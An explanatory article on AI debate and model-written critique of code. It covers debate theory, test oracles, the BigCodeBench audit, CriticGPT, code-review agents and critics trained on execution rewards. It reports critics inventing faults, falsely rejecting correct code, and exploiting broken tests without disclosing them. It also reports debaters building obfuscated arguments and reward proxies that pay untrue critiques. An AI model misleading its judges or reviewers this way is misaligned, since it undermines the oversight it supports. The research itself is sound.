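# AI Debate and Critique over Code, Tests and Computational Claims

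## Debate, critique and what a test run can show

AI debate is a way of checking the work of AI systems. The systems argue about an answer, and at least one can contest what another claims. A judge, who may be a person or a weaker model, decides which claim to accept. Critique is a simpler method in which a critic looks for faults in a proposer's solution. Researchers study both because people increasingly ask AI systems for work they could not do themselves and cannot easily assess.

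Computer programs are a special case of such work because people can test a claim about a program by running it. If a critic believes that a payroll routine fails for people hired on 29 February, someone can enter an employee with that hire date and check the result. Many claims about computations, such as the total of a column in a large dataset, can be checked the same way. But a run shows only what a program does with one input, and the dispute is usually about what it does with all inputs or what it ought to do.

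### Judging work one could not produce

Developers commonly train language models by rewarding answers that people rate highly. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) point out in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* that raters who cannot tell true answers from false ones will train a model to sound truthful, whether or not it is. The same problem arises with code, because a program of several thousand lines can look tidy, work on its author's examples, and still contain a fault that a careful reader would need days to find.

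Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed using a second AI system to find faults in the first one's answers. In their game, two agents see a question, each states an answer, and they take turns making short statements. A human judge reads the exchange and picks a winner, and each agent tries only to win. The proposal assumes that lying is harder than refuting a lie, and they regarded whether this holds in a particular setting as an empirical question. They compared debate to the board game Go. A novice cannot assess a master's move, but can watch two masters play on from it and count the score at the end. That game follows one path through an enormous tree of possible games, and a debate likewise follows one line of argument, chosen by two sides that are both trying to win. They also borrowed a result from complexity theory, the study of how much computation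 problems need. If both sides play perfectly, a judge limited to quick computations can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. When checking a single agent's answers, the same judge can settle only questions in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check. They offered all this as analogy, and did not expect trained models to reach all of PSPACE.

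In 2020, Barnes and Christiano described an "obfuscated arguments" problem in debate. As *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) summarises it, the debater on the wrong side could build long, complicated chains of argument to which the debater on the right side had no short and simple rebuttal. The 2018 theory also assumed that the honest side could simulate AI systems for an exponential number of steps, which no real system can do. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) designed protocols in which the honest side needs only a polynomial number of steps, even against an opponent who uses exponentially many.

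Experimenters usually test whether an opponent helps the judge by comparing debate with consultancy, in which one AI system argues for an answer unopposed. Michael and colleagues ran this comparison with people arguing and judging. The judges answered questions about science-fiction stories that only the debaters or the consultant could read, and the consultant argued for the wrong answer half of the time. Judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies. The difference disappeared when GPT-4 argued instead, so the benefit seems to depend on how well the debaters argue. Consultancy is also a rather weak baseline when the consultant must defend an answer it does not believe. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) therefore let the proposer write and defend its own solution in both procedures, and added a critic to the debates that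 could agree or disagree.

In the story experiment, debaters could quote from the story, and the software marked each quotation as verbatim, so a judge could trust the words without trusting the debater who selected them. Irving and colleagues had already stated the general requirement that whatever a debater reveals to the judge must be impossible to lie about. Two people cannot usefully debate whether a coin landed heads if nobody ever uncovers the coin. In a dispute about code, the closest equivalent to a verbatim quotation is the program's output, as reported by a machine that neither side controls.

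### The parts of a test

Suppose someone asks an AI system for a function that decides whether a year is a leap year. A function is a piece of a program that takes an input and returns an output. Here the input is a year and the output is True or False. The system replies with two lines of Python:

```
def is_leap(year):
    return year % 4 == 0
```

The expression `year % 4` gives the remainder after division by 4, so the function returns True for every year divisible by 4 and False for the rest.

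Whether the two-line function is correct depends on the specification, the statement of what the program should do. In this example, the specification is "for any year from 1601 to 2400, return True if the year is a leap year in the Gregorian calendar, and False otherwise." Microsoft's *Method to determine whether a year is a leap year* gives the calendar's rule that a year divisible by 4 is a leap year unless it is divisible by 100 but not by 400. So 2000 and 2400 are leap years, but 1700, 1800, 1900, 2100, 2200 and 2300 are not. The function gives the wrong answer for those six years and the right answer for the other 794.

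A unit test is a small piece of code that gives one function a chosen input and compares the output with an expected one. This test would expose the fault:

```
assert is_leap(1900) == False
```

Python stops with an error if the comparison after `assert` is false. The test's author needs a source for both the input, 1900, and the expected output, False. Software engineers call the source of the expected output a test oracle. The runner is the system that executes the code and reports the result. In a dispute between two AI systems, neither should be able to tamper with the runner.

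### One failure against any number of passes

A claim that a program is correct has the form "for every permitted input *x*, the output is right." In *Can Language Models Falsify?*, Sinha, Goel and colleagues (2025) write this as an implication, H(x) ⇒ P(x), where H(x) means that the input *x* meets the stated conditions and P(x) means that the program handles it properly. A counterexample is an input *x\** for which H(x\*) is true and P(x\*) is false. One counterexample is enough to refute the claim, so the year 1900 refutes the claim about the leap-year function even though the function is right for 794 other years.

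Passing tests usually cannot prove that code is correct. The Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra wrote that testing can serve "to show the presence of bugs, but never to show their absence." *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* notes that this is a slight exaggeration. If a function has a finite number of possible inputs, passing a test for every one proves it correct, provided the expected outputs are right. The leap-year function has 800 permitted inputs, so a laptop could test them all in an instant. But a function that takes two ordinary 64-bit numbers has about 3.4 × 10^38 possible inputs, which is far too many to test.

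What passing tests do provide is a probability, at least if somebody draws the inputs at random. Let *p* be the share of permitted inputs on which the program fails. One random test misses the fault with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* independent random tests all miss it with probability

(1 − *p*)^*n*.

The leap-year function fails on 3 years in every 400, so *p* = 0.0075. Fifty random years will all pass with probability 0.9925^50, or about 69%. A tester who wants a 95% chance of catching the fault needs about 398 random years, roughly half as many as testing all 800. A tester who knows the calendar rule can catch it by testing only the year 1900.

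A tester normally does not know *p*, but can use the formula to estimate an upper limit for it. If *n* random tests all pass, the tester can be 95% confident that the program fails on no more than about 3/*n* of the inputs. After 1,000 passes, the program could still fail on 3 inputs in 1,000, which may affect many people if it calculates pensions. The estimate also holds only for the range from which the tests were drawn. The leap-year function makes no mistakes between 1901 and 2099, because the only century year in that range is 2000, which is divisible by 400. A proposer could present 199 genuine passes from those years, so it matters a great deal who picks the tests.

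Testing a program fits the 2018 theory, in which Irving and colleagues represent a debate of two statements by the formula ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y). Alice has a winning answer *x* to the question *q* if the judge's check H comes out in her favour whatever reply *y* Bob makes. (This H is unrelated to the input conditions above.) If *x* is a program, *y* is an input, and the judge checks the output of running the program on that input, then Alice wins exactly when her program is right for every input, and Bob wins if he can name one that breaks it. The judge never has to understand the program. But the formula supposes that Bob finds a breaking input whenever there is one. If Bob is weaker than that, how strongly his failure to name one suggests that the program is right depends on how good he is at searching.

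The reverse is true of claims that something exists. "This program can crash" and "there is an input that gets past the password check" both mean that some input has a particular effect. A single run can prove such a claim, but failed attempts can't refute it unless they cover every possible input. A critic who says a program contains a bug is making this kind of claim, so a judge can fairly ask for the input that triggers it. If the critic can't provide one, the program may still be faulty.

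Claims about speed and accuracy mostly need statistics. Suppose a proposer claims that a spam filter sorts 94% of messages correctly. One misfiled message doesn't refute this, since the claim allows for six in every hundred. If the critic tries 50 random messages and the filter gets 45 right, that is 90%, but a filter with a true accuracy of 94% would do that badly or worse about 18% of the time. If it gets 450 right out of 500, the rate is still 90%, but the chance of a result at least that bad is below one in a thousand. Timings also vary from run to run, with the machine and with what else it is running, so a claim that one program is faster than another "on average" needs repeated measurements and an agreed set of inputs. But "it always answers within a second" is a claim about every input, so one slow answer refutes it.

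### How to dispute a counterexample

A failing run refutes a program only if the input was permitted, the expected output was correct, and the runner executed the actual program under the agreed conditions and accurately reported its output. Sinha and colleagues test whether models can find inputs that break faulty competition programs, and they use software to check the results. A script checks that the input is within the limits in the problem statement. The faulty program and a trusted solution then both run on that input, which counts as a counterexample if their outputs differ. This works well for programming contests because the organisers specify the limits and supply a correct solution. Elsewhere, a proposer whose program has failed can dispute any of the three conditions, sometimes with good reason.

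Whether the function is correct depends partly on which inputs the specification permits. If the specification had covered only the years from 1901 to 2099, the two-line function would be entirely correct, because 1900 would lie outside the range. If it had set no range, a critic might try the year 1500. The Gregorian calendar dates from 1582, and under the older Julian calendar every fourth year was a leap year, including 1500. Under the Gregorian rule, carried backwards, 1500 was an ordinary year. A critic and a proposer could argue at length about which rule applies, and running the function would not help them, because they already agree about what it returns.

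The expected output can be wrong even when it comes from a program that millions of people trust. Microsoft's *Excel incorrectly assumes that the year 1900 is a leap year* explains that Lotus 1-2-3, an early spreadsheet program, treated 1900 as a leap year because this made its date handling simpler. Microsoft copied the mistake into Multiplan and Excel so that users could move their worksheets between programs, and has kept it because correcting it now would shift almost every date in existing worksheets by a day. A judge who looked up 1900 in Excel's date system would therefore reject a valid counterexample. According to Microsoft, versions before Excel 97 handled only the years 1900 to 2078. A tester who used one of those versions as the oracle could try the two-line function on every available year and never see a failure. Microsoft's help page also contains a spreadsheet formula for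 leap years that gives the right answer for 1900, so Excel can give two different answers for the same year. If the specification had asked for a function that reproduces Excel's dates, True would be the right output for 1900.

Two people who faithfully run the same test on different machines might well report different results, because programs depend on the computer and software around them. One of the coding tasks that Elasky and colleagues examined asks for a chart of monthly sales, and a test checks that the marks along the horizontal axis are stored as Python integers. Matplotlib, the usual Python charting library, stores these marks as decimal numbers by default, so the test rejects every valid solution on Apple computers with recent versions of the library.

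The problem is worse when nobody runs the code. Elasky and colleagues also staged debates about competition programs in which the critic and the judge had to work out what the code would do by reading it. In one debate, the critic correctly noticed that a program fails when its input *n* is 0. The program prints 4 instead of the correct answer, 1, but the critic told the judge that it prints 0. The judge, a small open-weight OpenAI model called gpt-oss-20B, drew up a table of checks in which the program prints 1 because of a special case for *n* = 0 that the code does not contain. It then accepted the faulty program with a stated confidence of 0.99. Running the program would have prevented this wrong endorsement (the acceptance of an incorrect solution) by showing that the output is 4.

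### Where the expected output comes from

It is often easier to find out what a program did than to decide what it should have done. Software engineers call the second task the oracle problem, and they have worked on it at least since 1978, when William Howden introduced the term "test oracle." In *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, Barr, Harman and colleagues collected 694 publications on the subject from then until 2012. They define a test oracle as a procedure that accepts or rejects a program's behaviour, sometimes only for certain inputs, and they compare it with an imaginary "ground truth" that always gives the right verdict. An oracle is sound if everything it accepts is right, and complete if it accepts everything that is right. In a dispute about code, an unsound oracle accepts some faulty programs. An incomplete one rejects some correct behaviour, so a critic can raise a false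 alarm, reporting a fault that does not exist, and support it with a real failing run.

The most convenient oracle is a reference solution, a program that everyone already believes to be correct. Contests and benchmarks have one, and the judge only needs to compare outputs. This works less well when a task has several right answers. If the problem is to find any shortest route through a maze, two correct programs may return different routes, and comparing outputs would reject at least one of them. Sinha and colleagues excluded 152 of their 647 problems because they had several right answers or required the program to interact with a grader. A more basic limit is that someone who already has a trusted solution seldom needs another from an AI system, except to make it faster or to measure how good the system is.

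A tester without a reference solution can still check a property that any correct output must have. Every 400 consecutive Gregorian years contain exactly 97 leap years. The two-line function finds 100, so the tester knows it is wrong without looking up any year. Properties can also relate one run to another, which software engineers call metamorphic testing. Barr and colleagues give the example of a program for the exponential function e^x. Multiplying e^0.3 by e^−0.3 has to give 1, so the tester runs the program on 0.3 and on −0.3 and multiplies the results. This catches many mistakes, but a program that computed 2^x by accident would pass every time. The faulty leap-year function would likewise pass a test that any year and the year 400 years later get the same answer. Failing such a test proves that a program is wrong, but passing may show very little, depending on the property chosen.

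The remaining option is to compare two programs written separately for the same task and suspect a fault wherever they disagree. Davis and Weyuker suggested this for what they called "non-testable" programs, which people write to find an answer they don't already know. Many claims about computations involve such programs. For example, nobody has a list of expected results for a new climate simulation. Barr and colleagues describe an extension from fault-tolerant computing in which several versions run side by side and vote on the output. These methods depend on the versions being independent. Lotus 1-2-3, Multiplan and Excel all wrongly treated 1900 as a leap year, so a vote among them would have missed the error. Two solutions written by copies of one AI model are not very independent either, and might misread a task in the same way. A disagreement shows only that at least one program is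 wrong, and the judge still has to find out which.

A program that crashes or never finishes is wrong under nearly any specification, so detecting these failures requires almost no oracle. For other failures, the last resort is a person who knows what the program is for. That person usually works from a written description, and Barr and colleagues note that these tend to be partial and ambiguous.

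### Ambiguous specifications and the BigCodeBench audit

When a specification has two readings, an input can be a counterexample under one and a success under the other. Both debaters may then report their runs truthfully and still disagree about whether the program is correct. AI debates have produced a good deal of evidence on how common this is, largely by accident.

BigCodeBench is a widely used benchmark that compares AI systems on a fixed set of 1,140 Python tasks. Each task has a written description and a set of tests, 5.6 on average, that decide whether a system's code counts as correct. In *Inference-time generative debates on coding and reasoning tasks for scalable oversight* (2026), Elasky and Nakasako held debates over these tasks. The debates did not make judges more accurate than consultancy did, but the debaters' disagreements repeatedly led back to problems in the tasks themselves.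 When Elasky and Nakasako followed these up, they found that 171 tasks (15%) had broken tests and 208 (about 18%) had ambiguous specifications.

A fuller audit followed a few months later. Elasky and colleagues collected a debate transcript for every task, containing both debaters' code, their arguments and the results of running the tests. A language model then read each transcript together with the description, the tests and the reference solution, and listed what was wrong with the task. It flagged 646 tasks, or 57%. Some tasks had more than one problem:

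| Problem | Number found |
|---|---|
| The description has two or more reasonable readings | 552 |
| A test crashes or demands something impossible | 358 |
| The tests accept trivial or dummy solutions | 243 |
| The description contradicts itself or misdescribes the input or output | 72 |
| The description gives away too much of the solution | 6 |

They classed 927 of these 1,231 problems as major, meaning that a valid solution would fail or two reasonable readings would lead to opposite verdicts.

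The counts deserve some caution, because language models did most of the sorting and were compared with a stronger model on only five transcripts, though the two agreed on all five. Every new test also had to accept the reference solution before it could enter the revised benchmark. This keeps out tests that reject known good code, but it cannot reveal a reference solution that departs from the description. It is reassuring that the audit picked out nine of the ten tasks with the most discussed bug reports on the benchmark's public website, without access to those reports. The 57% figure is therefore imprecise, but it would be hard to argue that the faults are rare.

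The individual cases are easier to judge than the totals. One task asks for a series of dates that includes both the first and last day, so 1 to 10 January should give ten entries. The test subtracts one date from the other and expects nine. Both debaters wrote code that returned ten, and the judge accepted it, but it failed the test. In another task, the function has to read a constant called DATA, which the test file never defines, so every solution crashes. A third involves three files whose names all reduce to "txt" once the program removes the special characters. The test requires three files called "txt" in one folder, which no file system allows. The debaters' code added something to each name to keep the files distinct, so it failed the test.

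In each of these cases, the runner worked correctly and the code did fail the test. Elasky and colleagues argue that faulty tests damage debate more than consultancy, since only debate has a critic who can gain from them. The critic can truthfully say that the proposer's code will fail the tests, without mentioning that the tests are wrong. The argument is plausible, though faulty tests distort the results for every procedure. After the first round of repairs, Elasky and Nakasako saw judges' accuracy rise by 20 to 25 percentage points. Part of that rise must have come from correcting the answer key, because judges who accepted good code that a broken test rejected had been marked wrong.

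Repairing a task also means deciding what its author wanted. For the series of dates, Elasky and colleagues kept the test and reworded the description to match it, so nine became the right answer. They changed the description or the tests of 768 tasks and left 368 unchanged. They dropped the last four from the benchmark because each description had two readings that led to opposite verdicts on the same program, and no small rewording could resolve the ambiguity.

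## Model-written critiques of code

Unlike the BigCodeBench tasks, requests to ChatGPT for code seldom come with tests, so the contractors OpenAI pays to rate the answers have to find the faults themselves. In June 2024 the company announced CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that writes critiques to help them. The critic comments once, and a person decides whether the critique is right. Newer models have long surpassed CriticGPT, but its training method influenced later AI code reviewers, which still have many of its problems.

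### How OpenAI trained CriticGPT

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes CriticGPT, a model that receives a question and an answer containing Python code and writes comments, each about a passage quoted from the answer. It cannot run the code. OpenAI trained CriticGPT on people's ratings, much as it had trained ChatGPT.

For most of the training data, contractors inserted bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and described each bug as if they had just caught it in a code review. In one example, a contractor changed `[[] for _ in range(n)]`, which makes a list of *n* separate empty lists, to `[[]] * n`. The new code looks equivalent but repeats a single list *n* times, so a change to one entry appears in all of them. To keep the bugs subtle, OpenAI asked contractors to check that an existing critic missed each one in at least one of three attempts,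 but it did not enforce this strictly.

The contractor then compared four critiques of the altered code, three written by models and one taken from the contractor's own description. They scored each critique from 1 to 7 on whether it mentioned the inserted bug, whether it overlooked anything serious, whether it contained nitpicks or invented problems, and how good it was overall. OpenAI used the overall rankings to train a reward model, which predicts how highly a person would rank a critique. OpenAI then trained CriticGPT to write critiques that the reward model scores highly, using proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm that changes a model in small steps.

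Inserting bugs made the ratings more reliable because raters knew one thing a good critique had to mention. A contractor comparing two critiques of unfamiliar code must judge whether obscure claims are true and whether both critiques missed something important, and may simply choose the better-written one. McAleese and colleagues found that contractors agreed much more about whether a critique had caught the known bug than about whether it was comprehensive or contained nitpicks. They also agreed more about which critique was better overall when the code had a known bug. Critics trained only on unaltered code did far worse in automated evaluations. The drawback is that people don't make the same mistakes as ChatGPT. The inserted bugs were more severe on average and harder to spot than ChatGPT's own, and the trained critic learned to leave out kinds of error that were rare among the inserted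 bugs.

OpenAI added a search at the point when CriticGPT writes its critique. The software makes the model start by quoting a passage of the code, and samples four continuations. The reward model picks the best two, and the software extends each in four ways, again starting with a quoted passage. After four rounds there are 4 + 3 × (2 × 4) = 28 critiques, and the system keeps the one with the highest value of

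reward-model score + *λ* × number of quoted passages.

A larger *λ* favours longer critiques that list more problems. OpenAI could therefore make the critic more or less cautious without retraining it.

### What CriticGPT achieved

OpenAI compared CriticGPT with contractors from the pool that produced ChatGPT's training data. The contractors reported a median of five years' Python experience and spent a median of about 50 minutes on each critique. They could run the code and consult manuals, while CriticGPT could do neither. CriticGPT still caught substantially more of the inserted bugs, as did an ordinary version of ChatGPT prompted to write critiques. McAleese and colleagues think the main reason is that the contractors made fewer comments, followed by their unfamiliarity with particular Python libraries and the difficulty of some of the bugs, and say that some people could surely beat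 the models. They don't compare contractors who ran the code with those who only read it, so we can infer little from the result about how useful running it was.

On naturally occurring bugs, raters preferred model-written critiques to human ones in 63% of cases, according to the abstract of OpenAI's paper. *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), OpenAI's web page announcing CriticGPT, gives the same figure for how often raters preferred its critiques to ChatGPT's. Both figures are correct, since a table in the paper's appendix puts CriticGPT's win rate at 62.8% against human critiques and 62.7% against ChatGPT's. On inserted bugs, raters preferred model critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time, perhaps partly because the training data consisted mostly of such bugs.

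OpenAI also tried the critic on ChatGPT training data that a first rater had called "flawless", most of which was not code. When the critic objected to an answer, contractors reviewed it again with the critique. In 24% of these cases, they said the critique had found a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate check without critiques, a second rater marked "flawless" answers down this heavily only 6% of the time. The critic was evidently good at finding answers that deserved a second look, but we can't tell from this comparison how much its explanations helped, because only the 24% figure is limited to answers the critic had picked out. Some raters may also have accepted an objection because it sounded convincing. OpenAI acknowledges that trainers sometimes made mistakes after reading about bugs the model had invented.

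False alarms were the main drawback. Critiques that made more claims were more likely to mention the real bug, but also more likely to include a nitpick or an invented problem. CriticGPT raised fewer false alarms than ChatGPT but many more than people did. Contractors also edited CriticGPT's drafts, often deleting comments and less often adding their own. The edited critiques were more comprehensive than those people wrote alone, and raters preferred them 60% of the time. They contained fewer false alarms than CriticGPT's own critiques, though still more than those people wrote alone. McAleese and colleagues did not know which balance between missed bugs and false alarms would produce the best training data, because finding out would have meant repeating the whole data collection for each setting.

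An experiment in the paper's appendix comes closest to testing what matters for debate, whether critiques help a judge reach the right verdict. Contractors saw two solutions to a competition problem, one that had passed its tests and one that had failed, and had 20 minutes to identify which had passed without running either. Critiques from an early version of the critic, without the search, made no significant difference. McAleese and colleagues suspect that the critic was at a disadvantage, because they had sampled many solutions to get convincing ones but gave the critic only one attempt at each.

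### A critique in prose and a critique that runs

To illustrate CriticGPT, OpenAI used a request for a Python function that opens a file but refuses access to anything outside the directory `/safedir`. ChatGPT's function works out the file's absolute path and then applies this check:

```
if not absolute_file_path.startswith(absolute_safe_dir):
```

The function raises an error if the path does not start with `/safedir`. CriticGPT commented that this check was insecure because users could bypass it with symbolic links or similarly named directories. It advised using `os.path.commonpath` or a more robust method.

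The criticism is correct. The path `/safedir_private/key` starts with the same eight characters as `/safedir`, so it passes the check although the file is in a different directory. A programmer who thinks of such a path will see the problem immediately, but a judge who doesn't know Python has only CriticGPT's word for it. A critic with access to a runner could instead submit this:

```
os.makedirs("/safedir_private", exist_ok=True)
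open("/safedir_private/key", "w").close()
print(get_file_object("/safedir_private/key"))
```

The first two lines create a file outside the permitted directory, and the third tries to open it through the function. The function returns an open file when it should have refused. The request plainly rules this out, so the proposer can hardly dispute the expected output. But if the test didn't create the file first, ChatGPT's function would print "File not found." and return nothing. A judge might mistake that for a refusal, even though the path had passed the security check.

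Running code can also test the fix a critique recommends. CriticGPT named two weaknesses, but the one function it recommended, `os.path.commonpath`, fixes only one of them. The function compares only the text of the paths, so it would stop `/safedir_private/key` but not a symbolic link (a directory entry that leads to a file somewhere else) from inside `/safedir` to a secret file outside it.

Another of CriticGPT's criticisms was that the function opens files only for reading. Nobody had asked for a function that could write to files, so no run could fail because of this. McAleese and colleagues say that some of the critic's lesser criticisms were overstated. Requiring a failing run for every criticism would have removed this one, but it would also exclude some real faults that are hard to trigger on demand, such as one that appears only when two users save the same file at the same instant.

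### OpenAI's Codex reviewer

CriticGPT reviewed answers that fit on a page or two. Professional programmers mostly review pull requests, which are proposed changes to an existing project, and a change that looks harmless may break something in a file the reviewer never opens. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes the reviewer that OpenAI trained to check pull requests as part of its Codex coding models.

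Trębacz and colleagues found that GPT-5 caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms when it could search the whole repository and execute code than when it saw only the changed lines. Training for code review improved its reviews further. With CriticGPT, catching more bugs had meant accepting more false alarms, but giving GPT-5 better evidence reduced both missed problems and false alarms. They don't report separate results for repository access and execution, so reading the rest of the project might explain much of the improvement.

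They wanted the reviewer to comment only when the expected benefit exceeded the cost, which they express as

P(correct) × C_saved − C_verification − P(incorrect) × C_false alarm.

P(correct) is the probability that the comment is right, and P(incorrect) that it is wrong. C_saved is what the developer gains from learning about a real bug, C_verification is the work of checking the comment, and C_false alarm is the extra damage if the comment is wrong.

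Suppose that catching a bug now would save ten hours later, checking the comment takes 15 minutes, and a false alarm wastes another 30 minutes. The comment is then worth making if it has more than about a 7% chance of being right. But developers who get too many false alarms may stop reading the comments. If that raises the additional time wasted by a false alarm from 30 minutes to five hours, the threshold rises to 35%. A typo in a private notebook may not be worth mentioning even if the reviewer is certain of it, because checking the comment takes longer than the correction saves. A failing test makes the comment more likely to be right and quicker to check.

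OpenAI gave priority to avoiding false alarms and accepted that the reviewer would miss some bugs. The priorities are reversed for an automatic checker used to train a model that writes code. It has to catch as many mistakes as possible, and its false alarms don't annoy a developer. It can also use extra information about the task, whereas a reviewer working for customers often has to guess what the developer intended. Trębacz and colleagues therefore treat the two as separate tasks. They warn that training a model too hard against an oversensitive checker could teach it to write overcautious or oddly stylised code.

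In use, the reviewer commented on 36% of the pull requests that Codex had written by itself. Authors changed their code after 46% of those comments, compared with 53% of comments on pull requests written by people. OpenAI takes the similar rates as a sign that the reviewer still works on code from its own underlying model, whose blind spots it might share. That inference seems fair but weak, because authors can ignore a correct comment or be persuaded to change working code, and neither rate measures how many bugs the reviewer missed. In a separate test on known bugs, limiting the reviewer's computation hurt its performance more on Codex's code than on people's. Trębacz and colleagues also worry that teams will treat a review without comments as a guarantee.

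### Reviewers that can run tests

Several commercial code review tools now check their findings before showing them to users. According to The AI Engineer's *How CodeRabbit Actually Works*, the CodeRabbit agent writes and runs its own scripts in an isolated copy of the project and runs tests against the change. A second model then checks the findings and might, for example, discard a claim based only on a text search that found nothing. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* describes a team of agents that look for bugs in parallel, try to verify them and rank them by severity. Substantive comments now appear on 54% of Anthropic's own pull requests, up from 16%, but these figures don't measure how many of the comments are correct.

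*(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) provides a better measure of how many bugs such agents find. It uses 1,000 pull requests from 98 open-source projects, each containing a bug that people later identified and fixed. Each agent could read files and run code in a copy of the project as it stood at the time, and was not told that there was a bug. Three language models then voted on whether any of the agent's comments matched the known bug.

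The best agent, which used Claude Opus 5, identified the known bug within its first five comments in 71.9% of cases, compared with 47.7% for Claude Opus 4.6, a model only five months older. Opus 5 identified 79.6% of the bugs that human reviewers had caught before the change was accepted and 64.2% of those they had missed. Each review cost about $3 and took about ten minutes.

The agents rarely ran code, though they could. Opus 5 executed something in 9.7% of its turns, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.9%. Both spent most of their turns reading and searching. This may be sensible when a bug is visible in the changed lines, but some agents trusted misleading comments in the code or wrong descriptions of what a change did. With a prompt that encouraged more exploration, agents found up to 5.8% more of the bugs at about 10% higher cost. Yang and colleagues don't say whether the agents found the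 additional bugs by running code or by reading more of it.

Performance was up to 25.5% lower on 800 further tasks from a large company's private repositories. Only 23% of the bugs in those tasks were visible in the changed lines, compared with 46% in the open-source projects, and finding the rest required knowledge of the wider project or evidence from running it. The benchmark counts only the known bugs an agent finds, so a false alarm lowers the score only if it pushes the correct comment out of the top five.

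*Code Review Agent Benchmark* (2026) turns human reviewers' comments into tests. A model wrote a test for each comment, and the researchers kept only tests that failed on the code before the fix and passed afterwards. To score an AI reviewer, they give the reviewer's comments to a coding agent, which revises the code, and then run the hidden tests. This is more objective than asking a model whether two comments mean the same thing, but it measures whether a comment leads to a good repair, which a partly false comment can still do.

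### False alarms and rejected correct code

False alarms remain common in practice. *CRJudgeBench* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of 31,073 CodeRabbit comments, of which developers rejected 56.3%. The main reasons included false alarms, redundant or irrelevant suggestions, and misunderstandings of what the developer wanted, so not all rejected comments were false.

Adding another model to filter the comments can leave most of the invalid ones in place. Pan and colleagues asked models to decide whether review comments were technically correct, and let them search the project for evidence. GLM-5.3, the best general-purpose model they tested, recognised 98.7% of the valid comments as valid but only 20.8% of the invalid ones as invalid. Its overall accuracy was 70%, compared with 64% for accepting every comment. A model they trained specially for the task caught 37.7% of the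 invalid comments. The researchers had created most of the invalid comments artificially, by reversing a statement, changing the name of a function or attaching a comment to the wrong lines. A model that misses a comment attached to the wrong lines is not checking very carefully, but the results could be different for naturally occurring false alarms.

A critic can also reject an entire program that works. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, asked five models whether a Python function met a written requirement. The study used more than 700 tasks, each with a correct and a faulty version of the function, and the models could not run the code. One prompt asked only for a yes or no. A second also asked for an explanation, and a third asked for an explanation and corrected code whenever the answer was no. The table shows the share of correct programs that each model rejected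 on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems.

| Model | Verdict only | Verdict and explanation | Verdict, explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.2% | 58.5% | 73.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.2% | 34.1% | 36.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.6% | 23.2% | 34.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.3% | 86.6% | 84.1% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 24B | 35.9% | 31.1% | 48.8% |

The longest prompt led to more false rejections than the shortest for every model on all three benchmarks. It usually also led models to accept fewer faulty programs, but not by enough to justify the extra false rejections. On HumanEval, switching from the shortest prompt to the longest reduced the number of faulty programs GPT-4o accepted from four to zero, but increased the number of correct programs it rejected from 43 to 120.

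Jin and Chen classified the reasons given for 4,190 false rejections. In almost half, the critic claimed that the program's logic was wrong, often without giving an input that would show it. Another 14% relied on requirements the task did not contain, 13% on imaginary errors at the edges of a range, and 12% on a misreading of the task. Complaints about style were rare. Asking for a failing input would have exposed many of these claims, but not the invented requirements, because a critic can always find an input that violates a rule it made up.

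These models date from 2024 and 2025, and the prompts asked for the verdict before the explanation, so the explanation could not influence the verdict. Models that reason at length before they answer may do better. *CodeJudgeBench* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that such models were clearly better at judging code without running it, although swapping the order of two solutions could still change accuracy substantially.

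Jin and Chen reduced the false rejections by running the models' proposed fixes. When a model rejected a program, their filter ran the original and the fixed version on the benchmark's tests and on extra tests written by GPT-4o. The filter accepted the original if both versions passed and gave the same outputs, which meant the fix was unnecessary, or if only the "fixed" version failed. If the original failed and the fix passed, the rejection stood. Averaged across the models, false rejections on HumanEval fell from 54.8% to 16.3%, and few additional faulty programs got through. However, the filter could use the benchmark's own tests, which correct programs pass by definition, and a reviewer of new code would seldom have tests that good.

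### Training critics on execution results

CriticGPT was trained on people's judgments of its critiques. If a training problem comes with tests, developers can instead reward a critic based on the results of running code. This is cheaper than collecting human judgments, and the reward is harder to influence with good writing. How well the training works depends heavily on which result developers reward.

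Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning*, reward a critic when its advice leads to a working program. A separate model, the generator, writes a first draft. The critic reads the problem and the draft and suggests improvements, and the generator writes a revised version. The critic's reward is 1 if the revised program passes all the tests and 0 otherwise. During training it writes several critiques of the same draft, and the algorithm compares each reward *R* with the others in the group:

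*A* = (*R* − *μ*) / *σ*,

where *μ* is the group's mean reward and *σ* its standard deviation. If one critique out of four leads to a working program, it gets *A* ≈ 1.73 and the other three get −0.58. The critic then becomes more likely to write critiques like the successful one. Before this stage, Xie and colleagues had the model write critiques with the test results in view, then trained it to produce the same critiques without them.

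The trained critic never runs the code it reviews. On a set of hard competition problems, it raised the generator's success rate from 7.88% to 11.76% after one revision and 15.15% after three. An untrained critic reached 8.36% by reading the code alone and 11.76% when it could also see test results, so in this experiment training helped about as much as access to test results. The trained critic's revisions also broke about 11% of the drafts that were already correct after one round, compared with about 23% for the untrained critic.

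But the reward doesn't depend on whether the critique is true. Suppose a critic wrongly reports that the two-line leap-year function crashes on the year 0 and recommends the full Gregorian rule. If the generator follows the advice and writes a correct program, the critic gets full marks. Another critic correctly reports that the function is wrong for 1900, but the generator fails to fix it, and the critic gets nothing. If the draft was already correct and the generator ignores an invented objection, the critic isn't penalized. Xie and colleagues describe the success of the revision as a proxy, chosen because the quality of a critique is hard to measure directly. This proxy is reasonable if the aim is working programs, but less suitable for a critic whose comments will go to a judge, because the judge has to believe them. Training critics to win debates has a related problem, since a judge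 can be persuaded of something false.

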